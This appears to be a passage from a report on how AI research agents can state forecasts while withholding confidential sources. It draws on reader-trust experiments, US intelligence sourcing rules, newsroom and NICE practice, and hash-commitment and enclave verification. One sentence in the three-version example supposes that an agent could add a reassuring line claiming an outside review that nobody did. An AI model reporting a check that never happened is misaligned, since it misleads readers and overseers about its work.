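The last column averages over right and wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which explains why participants with no other information accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

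Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When a wrong answer came with both an explanation and sources, however, people accepted it almost as often as when it came with neither. A persuasive explanation can therefore cancel much of the benefit of showing sources.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, and they still got the answer wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Research agents' citations are often worse, as "Recording and checking the evidence for each claim" describes.

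These figures can replace the invented detection rates in the disclosure rule. Without explanations, participants rejected 31.8% of wrong answers when they had sources and 21.8% when they didn't. If the manager caught errors at the same rates, *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub> would be 0.10 instead of 0.40, and the benefit of showing the manager the confidential sources would fall from $80,000 to $20,000. A trivia experiment is a rough guide to a purchasing decision, but this result is a reason to give the memo to a reviewer whose job is to read it.

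### Putting a few passages beside the claim

More readers might catch errors if checking took less effort. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 Americans to check answers that an AI model had drawn from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The first group could open the full article, the second saw the three paragraphs that search software ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

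| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |

The last row follows from the two rows above it. If 30% of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is

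(accuracy − acceptance + 0.30) / 0.60

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in errors caught was large. People who saw the explanation accepted nearly every answer, which barely lowered their overall score because most answers were right. A manufacturer that measured only how often its managers agreed with a mostly accurate agent would also miss this problem.

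The explanation group had a hard task because the researchers told the explaining model to justify the answer, right or wrong, and told participants that a different AI would check it. An honest checker would probably mislead people less. The study also excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened enough of the supporting material, so it shows how readers use passages they have opened but doesn't measure how many readers would open them.

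Three paragraphs can also leave out something important. When answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over the passage group could be due to chance. The manufacturer should therefore put two or three passages beside each important claim and link to the full document where it can. For the supplier's filings, it should quote the sentence on page 14 about deliveries as well as cite the filing. It should list the wire report only once.

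A similar approach worked for claims about data. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants could open a small window showing the steps of the analysis behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, the window made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. For incorrect claims, it also worked better than showing the program code, presumably because the steps were easier to read.

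Usable evidence can also keep a reader from rejecting a sound judgment. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied physicians who answered medical questions and could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's. When the physician was wrong and the system was right, physicians switched to the system's answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they judged that at least one citation supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) otherwise. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so easier questions may account for part of the gap. Still, hiding the memo could lead the manager to ignore a correct warning about the supplier.

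### Showing the case against the judgment

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers who couldn't check an answer. They gave high school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The five groups had 25 people each, and every person judged eight answers.

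| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

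In the study by Palod and colleagues, raw reasoning gave the same accuracy as arguments on both sides, and practically the same difference between right and wrong answers. People shown a reasoning summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people shown nothing. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

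Readers accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. That matters to the manufacturer if acting on a wrong forecast is worse than ignoring a right one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point difference from the group shown nothing has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be chance. No group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

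Other evidence makes the benefit more believable. In the debate experiments described earlier, people often judged better after hearing an opponent. Kim and colleagues found that participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when Theta's explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Conflicting statements give readers a reason to doubt an answer even when they know little about the subject.

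The supplier report should therefore put the filing's statement that deliveries were "broadly on schedule" next to the 90%, not in an appendix. It should also include the agent's reason for giving the statement little weight.

Asking readers which format they find helpful would mislead the manufacturer. Palod and colleagues' participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time and the raw reasoning 56.5%, yet the one-sided argument led participants to accept more wrong answers than any other format did. Participants who found the raw reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right.

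### Why the experiments seem to disagree

| Study | Main outcome | What readers could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Trust | A web address, by hovering | Citations raised trust |
| Kim and colleagues | Reliance and accuracy | Relevant pages, by clicking | Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers |
| Irons and colleagues | Reliance and accuracy | Passages on the screen | Passages exposed more errors than explanations did |
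| Palod and colleagues | Reliance and accuracy | Nothing outside the answer and its explanation | A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right and wrong answers |

A citation suggests that an answer has support even before readers open it, and opening it lets them check. Ding and colleagues mostly measured the effect of seeing a citation, because readers left over 90% of the cited answers unchecked. Irons and colleagues measured the effect of checking, because they kept only data from people who had looked at the sources.

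In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources made participants less likely to accept its answer. They also raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although most of those answers were wrong. If the experiment had measured only confidence, sources would have looked harmful.

Lower trust doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that matched each claim in an AI answer with its evidence. They trusted language models less than with an ordinary interface (an effect of 0.44 standard deviations), but they relied on the answers about as much. Several made few edits because they were short of time. The manufacturer should therefore judge a report format by the decisions its managers make with it rather than by how much they say they trust it.

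### Telling readers that something is missing

Readers sometimes notice that sources are missing without being told. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that left out the names of evidence sources. Participants often said they needed to know the source to judge its reliability. The researchers kept the names out to avoid bias and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. A manufacturer could give its manager the same assurance about the evidence in the memo, but only if someone had checked that evidence.

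A report that lists the five public items and omits the other three gives the manager no such clue, because the list looks complete, so it needs a plain notice of the omission. In the closest evidence on how notices work, *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers which of two AI answers they trusted more, one of which was based on better material. The workers then saw the same pair with accurate notes on each answer's quality. A weaker answer might carry a note that it had no traceable origin, or that it covered one aspect and might miss others.

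Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. However, six workers supplied 180 of the comparisons. The workers also saw two answers side by side, while the purchasing manager has only one forecast. The notes concerned nonexistent sources or missing topics, not evidence that someone had chosen to withhold.

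No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling readers that a source was deliberately withheld changes how much they rely on a judgment. A manager, for example, might discount a forecast that rests on an unseen memo, or trust it more because it seems to draw on inside information.

A standard notice is unlikely to help the manager tell good forecasts from bad. If every report carries the line "some sources are confidential", readers may become more or less cautious in general, but they cannot use the line to identify which report is wrong. Łajewska and Balog's notes were informative because they differed between strong and weak answers. A useful notice would also vary by report, stating how much of the forecast depends on withheld material and whether a reviewer has read it.

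A confidence label is a poor substitute for sources. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who interpreted confidence percentages in different ways. Their interpretations included the chance that the answer was right and the share of the answer that was accurate. One user assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer.

The manufacturer should include a notice even without evidence that it improves decisions, to avoid a lie of omission. To measure the effect, it can show people old forecasts, some with planted errors, in versions with no notice, a standard notice and a specific one. If a notice makes people reject sound and unsound forecasts equally often, it has only made them more cautious. It would take about 135 judgments of unsound forecasts per version to detect a fall in their acceptance from 80% to 65%, so a company with few purchasing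 managers would have to recruit outside participants.

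## Writing a report that protects sources and still informs

US intelligence agencies have the most developed rules for reporting judgments to readers who can't see the sources. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate, for example because a policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations. The purchasing manager is in a similar position with the employee interview. The manufacturer can adapt most of these rules to its supplier forecast, which is 70% now that the agent counts the wire report only once.

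### Four ways to present sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies. Its Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), gives analysts four tools.

| Device | When analysts use it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | Whenever the text cites a source directly or part of the analysis depends on one | An endnote with the originator, a unique identifier, the title, date and page, a source descriptor unless the text has one, and markings that show how secret the note, the information and the whole document are |
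| Appended reference citation | Optionally, for background that didn't affect the analysis | A secrecy marking, details for finding the material if readers can get it, and the reason for including it |
| Source descriptor | To explain a source's quality where it bears on a judgment, or to warn that the information is much older than the source | A short account of factors such as access, accuracy, motive, possible bias, expertise and possible deception |
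| Source summary statement | ODNI strongly encourages it, especially for complex reports | The strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and where they agree or conflict |

An endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. An analyst writing about the supplier would therefore cite the wire report instead of its three reprints, and be less likely to count it as three sources. ODNI also forbids analysts from adding background references just to show how much they read. That would rule out the padded source lists that some commercial research agents produce.

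Analysts can write their own descriptors for public sources, but they must take descriptors of secret sources from the document that reported the information. They must mark and explain any substantial change. A research agent needs the same rule because it could easily call the employee "reliable" without any basis. The interviewer should write the descriptor soon after the interview, and the agent should copy it.

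An endnote shows that a judgment depends on a source, but not how much. The source summary statement comes closest to showing this, yet ODNI doesn't require it. The manufacturer should require it, because readers who know that a forecast rests mostly on two people will treat it differently from one that rests on eight independent sources.

### Hiding a source without losing it

An endnote can reveal a secret that the main text protects, so ODNI lets analysts leave out parts of the endnote, such as the source's title, as long as authorised staff can still find the source from the rest. If a document has an identifier that is not itself secret, analysts can leave out everything else.

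The manufacturer could refer to the customer memo by a code such as M-1. A reviewer with permission can use the code to open the memo, but the purchasing manager learns nothing from the code. It shouldn't contain a name, place or date. It should also change with each report, because a reader who saw M-1 in five reports could combine what each one revealed about the customer. Removing the codes from readers' copies is even safer, if the manufacturer keeps a coded copy for reviewers.

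A sanitized version of an intelligence report is a less secret version of it. A tearline is a version cleared for wider release, often printed below a line so that staff can separate it from the rest of the report, including the endnotes. Directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), requires sanitized versions to match the fuller report in their facts, judgments, confidence levels and probabilities. An analyst can leave out details but can't change "likely" to "possible" for a wider audience.

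Directive 208 also reduces how much analysts have to hide. If several sources give similar information and are similarly credible, analysts should use the least secret one. For example, if a public court filing described the same late order as the memo, the manufacturer could cite the filing and leave the memo out of that sentence.

Sanitized copies normally keep some sourcing, but ODNI has analysts remove all of it before they publish a report. Removing all sourcing is a poor model for the manufacturer, because it can publish its two filings and the wire report without harming anyone.

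Under Directive 206, agencies must also keep the fully sourced report with every sanitized version, so that someone can later compare them. They must preserve a record of sources that may change or disappear, such as web posts and phone calls, for at least a year. If a report gives a period for which its judgments remain valid, agencies keep the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter.

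If the manufacturer applied this rule literally to a six-month supplier forecast, it could delete the interview notes just as it learned whether the forecast was right. It should keep the notes long enough to score the forecast and answer a complaint from the supplier's owner, unless it promised the employee that it would delete them sooner.

In a crisis, an agency can send out a report before its sourcing is complete, but it must reissue it with full sourcing as soon as it can, and within 30 days. If the purchasing manager needs an answer today, the manufacturer could send the 70% marked "sources not yet checked". But if the manager will place orders next week, a month is too long to wait for the checked version.

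### Stating likelihood and confidence

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for how analysts work and write. The first is to describe the quality and credibility of the sources and methods behind a judgment, using the descriptors from Directive 206. The second covers uncertainty and assigns a fixed term to each range of probabilities. "Likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, so correcting the supplier forecast from 90% to 70% also changes its wording from "very likely" to "likely."

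Analysts must not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Likelihood is the chance that the event will happen, and confidence is how far the analyst trusts the basis for that estimate, including the sources. An analyst should have high confidence in a 70% forecast that comes from the delivery records of hundreds of similar suppliers, and much less in one that comes mainly from two people the reader can't identify.

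ODNI also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgments. "A customer's order arrived late" is information, while "the delays will continue" is a judgment. When a judgment changes, analysts have to say so and explain what new information or reasoning changed it. A new report that put the supplier forecast at 70% without mentioning the earlier 90% would break this rule. It might also lead the purchasing manager to think the supplier had improved, when the manufacturer had only corrected a counting error.

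### Citing the AI

On December 2, 2024, ODNI issued standard 206-01 for citing public and commercial information. The standard also covers AI tools. Eliot Jardines, who once led ODNI's open-source work, told Federal News Network that companies can use it because it is unclassified, and that the 2017 document it replaced was not public.

In a guide for investigators, Pangea Research explains that analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. The same model can give different results with a different prompt, version or settings. Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source, treating its training data as the source's access to information and its accuracy rate as the source's reliability.

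The comparison works better for accuracy than for access. The manufacturer can report its own test results, such as the share of the agent's citations that passed a recent check, but it knows little about what a commercial model learned in training. Citing the agent also can't replace citing the memo, because the agent produced the 70% but the statement that an order arrived late came from the customer.

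Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces a sample AI descriptor from the standard. The descriptor includes the platform's name and the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. This shows what the analyst requested but not whether the citations were real. A prompt can also expose a source. If the manufacturer had asked its agent to "check the customer's claim about brackets ordered in March", quoting that prompt would reveal what the report was meant to hide. The full prompt therefore belongs in the reviewer's copy.

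The 2024 standard also applies to data a vendor has collected from others. According to Pangea Research, the citation should identify who created the data, where it is hosted and what the vendor changed. The supplier report should therefore specify whether the shipping database contains recorded arrival dates or the vendor's estimates.

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to design their AI so that staff can still follow Directives 203 and 206 where these apply. Agencies must keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable, and staff remain accountable for the analysis. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or the protection of sources and methods prevents it. That exception could apply often in an intelligence agency. The manufacturer has no comparable reason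 to hide that an agent made the forecast.

If an AI system could reveal secret data it has seen, ODNI normally has staff give its output the same protection as the most secret of that data. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer should treat everything its agent writes after reading the memo as confidential until a person clears it. A second agent that has seen only the cleared text, and so can't leak the memo, could then draft the public version.

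In April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no person helped write it. Ellis expects all the agency's analytic software to include AI "co-workers" within two years. They would draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. This check could find a missing source descriptor, but it couldn't establish from the draft alone whether a descriptor was true.

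Analysts are still working out how to evaluate and cite AI's contributions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. The open questions it lists include how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves and how to distinguish it from human judgment. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief, from May 2026, argues that source descriptions should also cover the data an AI system used, its prompts and the reasons for choosing that model.

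The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues for a larger change. Finished reports leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed, so it proposes storing these judgments as structured data that readers can explore. The article acknowledges that this method has no long record of results, and the team behind it, which is building an AI-based intelligence team, has something to gain from the method's adoption. Their system records the judgments of human analysts because they don't trust a model's account of its own reasoning. The manufacturer's agent makes the judgment itself, so the manufacturer needs the removal tests described earlier instead.

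### The source called Curveball

In an October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, US intelligence agencies said that the country had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He admitted to the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had invented the story.

German intelligence questioned him and wouldn't let the Americans interview him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed on about 100 reports of what he said without establishing whether he was telling the truth. An American official who met him in 2000 had doubts about him, and a German official warned a senior CIA officer in 2002 that he might be a fabricator. Officials later disagreed about who in the CIA had heard that warning.

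A US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the failure and reported in 2005. It found that the estimate had not made clear to policymakers how heavily its claims about biological weapons depended on Curveball, or how serious the doubts about him were. Other sources had seemed to confirm his story, but the DIA had already labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002, and the estimate still used that man's information.

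Secrecy made the error harder to catch, because the analysts couldn't question the source and policymakers couldn't see that the case rested on him. But secrecy was only part of the problem. Some people with access knew of the doubts, and many analysts found the story believable because it fitted what they already thought about Iraq.

A good source summary statement would have told policymakers that the claim depended almost entirely on one man whom the CIA had never questioned. A descriptor might have helped less, because under today's rules analysts would have taken it from the reports about Curveball, and any doubts missing from those reports could have been missing from the descriptor too. The manufacturer should therefore let anyone who has dealt with a source add a warning to the source's entry in the evidence record, and should send that warning to everyone whose reports used the source.

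A published version of the estimate was even less cautious. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that it had dropped phrases such as "we judge", which made the agencies sound more certain than they were. The matching rule in Directive 208 now forbids such omissions.

### Reviewers who belong to the same organisation

The intelligence rules let authorised staff look up a hidden source, but nearly all of them have security clearances and many work for the agency that wrote the report. They may share its assumptions and may fear for their jobs.

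On February 20, 2026, the CIA announced that its director had ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised for failing to meet analytic standards and remain independent of politics (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had selected the reports from hundreds written over the past decade. An internal review led by Ellis agreed with the board.

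Either the board was right and the agency's own reviewers had let biased reports through for years, or it was wrong and political appointees had used the standards to remove work they disliked. An outsider can't tell which without the full reports and their sources. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and revoked clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. Reviewers who have access may hesitate to use it if their employer can take it away.

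The manufacturer's risk team may face milder pressure if the head of purchasing already wants to drop the supplier. An outside auditor is safer if the research team can't end the auditor's contract because it dislikes the findings.

### What newsrooms do differently

News agencies also protect sources, but they publish for the general public. The Associated Press (AP) allows anonymous sources only for information, not opinion, and only if the information is vital to the story and the agency can't get it on the record. A manager must approve the material and know the source's identity. The story has to describe the source as fully as it safely can and explain why the source wanted anonymity. AP reporters can't write that someone declined to comment if the story quotes that person anonymously.

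An intelligence analyst, by contrast, may know a human source only through a descriptor. The AP's rule lets someone other than the reporter ask who the source is and what they might gain, and that person can stop the story. The check isn't independent, because that person also works for the AP.

The manufacturer should require the interviewer to ask the employee, before the interview begins, for permission to give their name to one reviewer. If the employee refuses, the manufacturer can still use the interview but should tell readers that only the interviewer knows who the source is.

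The AP also gives readers a description of an anonymous source and the reason for anonymity, whereas readers of a published intelligence report may see no sourcing at all.

### Describing the employee interview

A descriptor can fail by saying too little or too much.

| Descriptor | Problem |
|---|---|
| "A reliable source close to the supplier" | Gives no reason to think the source is reliable and doesn't explain how they know |
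| "A night-shift supervisor on the bracket line who was passed over for promotion in March" | Shows the source's access and motive, but the supplier's owner could identify them at once |

A better version for the purchasing manager would be:

> This account comes from a person with direct knowledge of the supplier's production, interviewed once in the past six months. They saw the delays they described but can't see the supplier's full order book. They may have a personal reason to criticise the supplier. No document confirms their account.

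This wording lets the manager see how the source knows about the delays and what the source might have missed. It mentions the possible grievance, which counts in the supplier's favour, but not the lost promotion. It avoids the word "employee" because the report might reach the owner, who would then look for the person inside the company, and it uses "they" to avoid revealing the source's sex.

The reviewer should get the second descriptor in the table, because the job and the lost promotion help in judging whether the source exaggerated. If the manufacturer can't write a version for the manager that is both safe and true, it should shorten the descriptor and say that it has left something out, rather than invent a harmless job for the source.

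### Saying what is missing and how much it matters

In the notice of withheld sources recommended in the previous section, the agent should state what kind of material it is withholding and why, how the forecast would change without that material, and whether anyone independent has read it.

The clearest way to show how much a forecast depends on withheld sources is to give it with and without them. Suppose that, in the corrected forecast, the memo doubles the odds of missed deliveries and the interview multiplies them by 1.8. Removing both lowers the forecast from 70% to 39%. Also removing the shipping database leaves the filings and the wire report, which alone would give only 34%, barely above the 30% rate for similar suppliers.

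As with the removal tests, a figure for the interview alone would reveal that the employee said something damaging. The purchasing manager should therefore get one combined figure for both confidential sources, and only the reviewer should see a figure for each. If a report had just one confidential source, any figure for confidential material would reveal that source's effect, so the manufacturer could say only that the forecast "depends substantially on confidential information".

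### The supplier forecast in three versions

The reviewer's version contains everything needed to find and test the evidence. In this example, the manufacturer's promises to the customer and the employee allow one outside reviewer to read their material.

> The supplier is likely (70%) to miss deliveries in the next six months. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. A customer and an employee describe serious delays, but the customer competes with us for the supplier's capacity and no document confirms the employee's account. We found no sign that the two had spoken to each other. This forecast replaces an earlier one of 90%, which counted one wire report three times. We have no new information about the supplier. Without M-1 and E-1, the forecast would be 39%. A research agent made this forecast from stored evidence. The evidence record contains the agent's model version, settings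 and full prompt.

| Code | Source | Descriptor | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1, P-2 | Supplier's filings, including page 14 of P-1 | Written by the supplier, which wants to reassure customers; gives averages only | 79% |
| P-3 | Wire report | The original of three news articles; the reprints add nothing | 54% |
| D-1 | Licensed shipping database | The vendor estimates some arrival dates | 65% |
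| M-1 | Customer memo, paragraphs 3 and 4 | First-hand account of one late order; the customer would gain if we left | 54% |
| E-1 | Interview notes, page 2 | Night-shift supervisor on the bracket line; passed over for promotion in March | 56% |

Removing the filings raises the forecast because they are the only evidence in the supplier's favour. The reviewer should open both the filings and the evidence against the supplier.

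The client, here the purchasing manager, gets the same judgment with less detail about the two people.

> The supplier is likely (70%) to miss deliveries in the next six months. This replaces our earlier forecast of 90%, which counted one news report three times. The supplier's position has not changed. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Another customer of the supplier and a person with direct knowledge of its production both describe serious delays. The customer could benefit if we ordered elsewhere. The other person may have a reason to criticise the supplier, and no document confirms their account. A licensed shipping database and a wire report also point to delays. The supplier states in its filing that deliveries are "broadly on schedule" (page 14), but this is an average over all customers. We promised confidentiality to the customer and the other person, so this report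 withholds their names and full accounts. Without those accounts, our forecast would be 39%. An outside reviewer has read both and confirmed that they support what we say here. An AI research agent made this forecast. Links to the two filings and the wire report follow.

The report should include the sentence about the outside reviewer only if the review has taken place. The manufacturer should write that sentence, because an agent could add a reassuring line about a check that nobody did.

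Most manufacturers would never publish such a forecast. Suppose this one has to explain a supply risk to its investors.

> The supplier is likely (70%) to miss deliveries in the next six months. Confidence in this forecast is moderate. The supplier's filings and a wire report, linked below, would not be enough to support it. The forecast depends substantially on confidential information, which we can't describe further without risking harm to others. An outside reviewer has read that information and confirmed that it supports what we say here. An AI research agent made this forecast.

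The supplier's owner will read this version, so it doesn't reveal that a customer or an employee spoke to the manufacturer. It also leaves out the 39% and the number of confidential sources. Investors can check the public evidence and learn that it isn't enough to justify the forecast.

The 70%, the word "likely" and the moderate confidence are the same in all three versions. A cautious lawyer might want the public version to say that the supplier "may face some delays", but investors would then get a different judgment than the purchasing manager does. If the manufacturer isn't willing to publish the 70%, it should publish no forecast.

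Naming the supplier lets investors check its filings, but the supplier could lose other customers over accusations that its owner can't examine. The manufacturer should ask the owner for a response before publication, as a newspaper would, and print that response with the forecast.

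## Confirming the evidence without revealing it

Two versions of the supplier report state that an outside reviewer has read the confidential evidence, but their readers have to take the manufacturer's word for it. The manufacturer could offer stronger assurance, ranging from a human review with strict rules to cryptographic proofs about an AI model's output. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) describes such proofs as still infeasible for large models.

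### A reviewer who sees everything

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which medicines are worth their price. Drug companies often offer the service secret discounts, so NICE has to judge value for money using prices it can't publish. *Developing the guidance*, a chapter of NICE's manual, sets out the procedure.

1. The organisation that submits evidence marks the confidential passages and lists each one on a checklist with the reason for secrecy. If the checklist is missing, NICE treats nothing in the document as confidential.
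2. An external assessment group and the committee that makes the recommendation receive everything. NICE's *Principles for marking and redacting confidential information in technology appraisals* (2023) limits the unredacted submissions to committee members without conflicts of interest.
3. The assessment group uses public list prices for rival medicines in its main report. It then repeats the key calculations with the real prices in a confidential appendix.
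4. The public gets redacted papers. If a hidden figure is likely to be fundamental to the decision, its owner usually has to supply at least a description in words of what it shows.

NICE also doesn't allow some things to be kept secret, including a study's methods, the critical appraisal of the evidence, and opinions and assumptions. Under the same rule, the manufacturer could withhold the customer memo but would have to disclose how its agent merges duplicate articles.

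Sometimes NICE has to hide a result because readers could use it to work out a secret price. Suppose a medicine has a list price of £50,000 per patient, the existing treatment costs £10,000, and the new medicine gives patients one extra year in good health. If NICE published the true cost of that extra year as £25,000, anyone could add the £10,000 and find that the health service pays £35,000, a 30% discount. NICE can therefore state only whether the result is above or below the level it considers good value, but it still publishes the health gain. The manufacturer faces the same problem when it decides whether to print the forecast without the interview, because readers could use the forecast to work out what was said.

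Companies aren't allowed to see their rivals' discounts either, although these affect the result. Each company must build its economic model with a field for every medicine's discount, which accepts any value from 0% to 100%. The assessment group checks that the field works, then enters the secret figure. The company knows how the calculation uses its rival's price without knowing the price.

The public has to trust the committee to be competent and discreet, and the company to be honest about what it handed over. To guard against omissions, NICE requires the company's medical director to sign a statement that it has disclosed all the necessary trial data, and requires the company to let medicines regulators send their copies to NICE directly. The supplier reviewer should likewise ask the customer for the memo and any related emails, instead of accepting the manufacturer's copy.

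NICE has more power than the manufacturer. A manufacturer that wants the health service to buy its medicine has good reason to accept these terms, but the customer gains little by letting a stranger read its memo. When the customer agrees, a reviewer bound to confidentiality is the best choice for most judgments. Under the disclosure rule given earlier, the review was worth far more than its cost and the added risk of a leak.

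### A hash published in advance

A reviewer who reads the memo in March can't tell whether someone at the manufacturer edited it in February. A hash function can reveal such an edit. SHA-256, the most common one, turns a file of any length into a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string.

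If the manufacturer publishes the string, or hash, when the memo arrives, it commits itself to that exact text without showing it. Anyone who later receives the memo can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. This takes almost no time. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, takes about 192 microseconds to hash each item, and at that speed 5,000 passages would take about a second.

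A hash alone doesn't hide short or predictable text. If the manufacturer published the hash of the customer's name, the supplier's owner could hash the names of all 40 customers and see which one matched. The manufacturer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until it reveals the text.

An operator could also cheat by committing to several versions and revealing only the convenient one. For example, it could publish the hashes of a 30% forecast and a 90% forecast, then reveal whichever turned out better. The remedy is a public list that keeps every commitment visible. *Scalable Data Notarization Leveraging Hybrid DLTs* (2025) describes such a scheme, in which a public blockchain holds only the sequence of hashes. An outsider can check that an item, once listed, remains in every later version of the list.

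Operators have to set up cryptographic protection for retrieved sources themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the AI services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none provides it. Their citations are text the model wrote, and nothing ties them to a fixed copy of the source.

### Committing to the customer memo

The manufacturer could apply this method to the memo as follows.

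1. **Split the evidence.** On the day of the forecast, software divides the evidence record into 64 passages. It labels each one, for instance "M-1, paragraph 3 of 5", and adds a different random number to each.
2. **Build a tree of hashes.** The software hashes every passage, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The 64 hashes become 32, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.
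3. **Publish the last hash.** The manufacturer sends it to an outside timestamping service and prints it in all three versions of the report. The hash doesn't show that a memo exists. If every report's tree has 64 places, with blanks to fill the gaps, it doesn't show how much evidence there was either.
4. **Open only what a reviewer needs.** Five months later, the supplier's owner claims that the manufacturer invented the complaint. The manufacturer gives the reviewer paragraph 3, its random number and six other hashes, one for each level of the tree. The reviewer recomputes the last hash and compares it with the printed one.

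If the two match, the manufacturer had that exact paragraph on the day of the forecast. The reviewer needs to trust only the hash function and the service that recorded the date. The label also shows that four more paragraphs should exist, so the reviewer can ask for the fourth, in which the customer admits changing the design in April.

The matching hash doesn't show who wrote the memo, since the manufacturer could have forged it before hashing it. A digital signature from the customer would show that the memo came from the customer. The match also doesn't show that the agent read the paragraph. If the manufacturer has promised the employee that it will destroy the interview notes, the commitment would be useless for those passages because the manufacturer could no longer produce them to be checked against the hash.

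### A check inside a secure enclave

A reviewer who can't read the confidential text can ask the manufacturer to remove the memo and run the agent again, but has to trust the manufacturer to do so honestly. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, reduces the need for that trust. It is an isolated part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside.

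1. The manufacturer and the reviewer agree on a program that makes the forecast ten times with the memo and ten times without it. Both keep the program's hash.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave, hashes it, and signs the result with a key that the chip's maker built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The reviewer checks that the hash is the agreed one. The manufacturer then sends the evidence in encrypted form, and only the program in the enclave can decrypt it.
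4. The program returns the forecasts and the hash of the evidence it used. The reviewer compares that hash with the one in the report, so the manufacturer can't substitute a milder memo for the test.

The reviewer learns that the agreed program ran on the committed evidence and gave these forecasts. But if the program checks evidence poorly, running it correctly in the enclave doesn't fix that.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe enclaves as fast. Google and Amazon already rent them out, and Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support them. But according to Ansari, none of the four AI providers lets customers run its models in an enclave through its ordinary interface. He thinks the remaining work would take two to three years and that product decisions, rather than missing technology, are delaying it. For now, the manufacturer would need to use a model with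 downloadable weights. If a commercial model made the original forecast, the manufacturer would be testing a different model from the one that made it.

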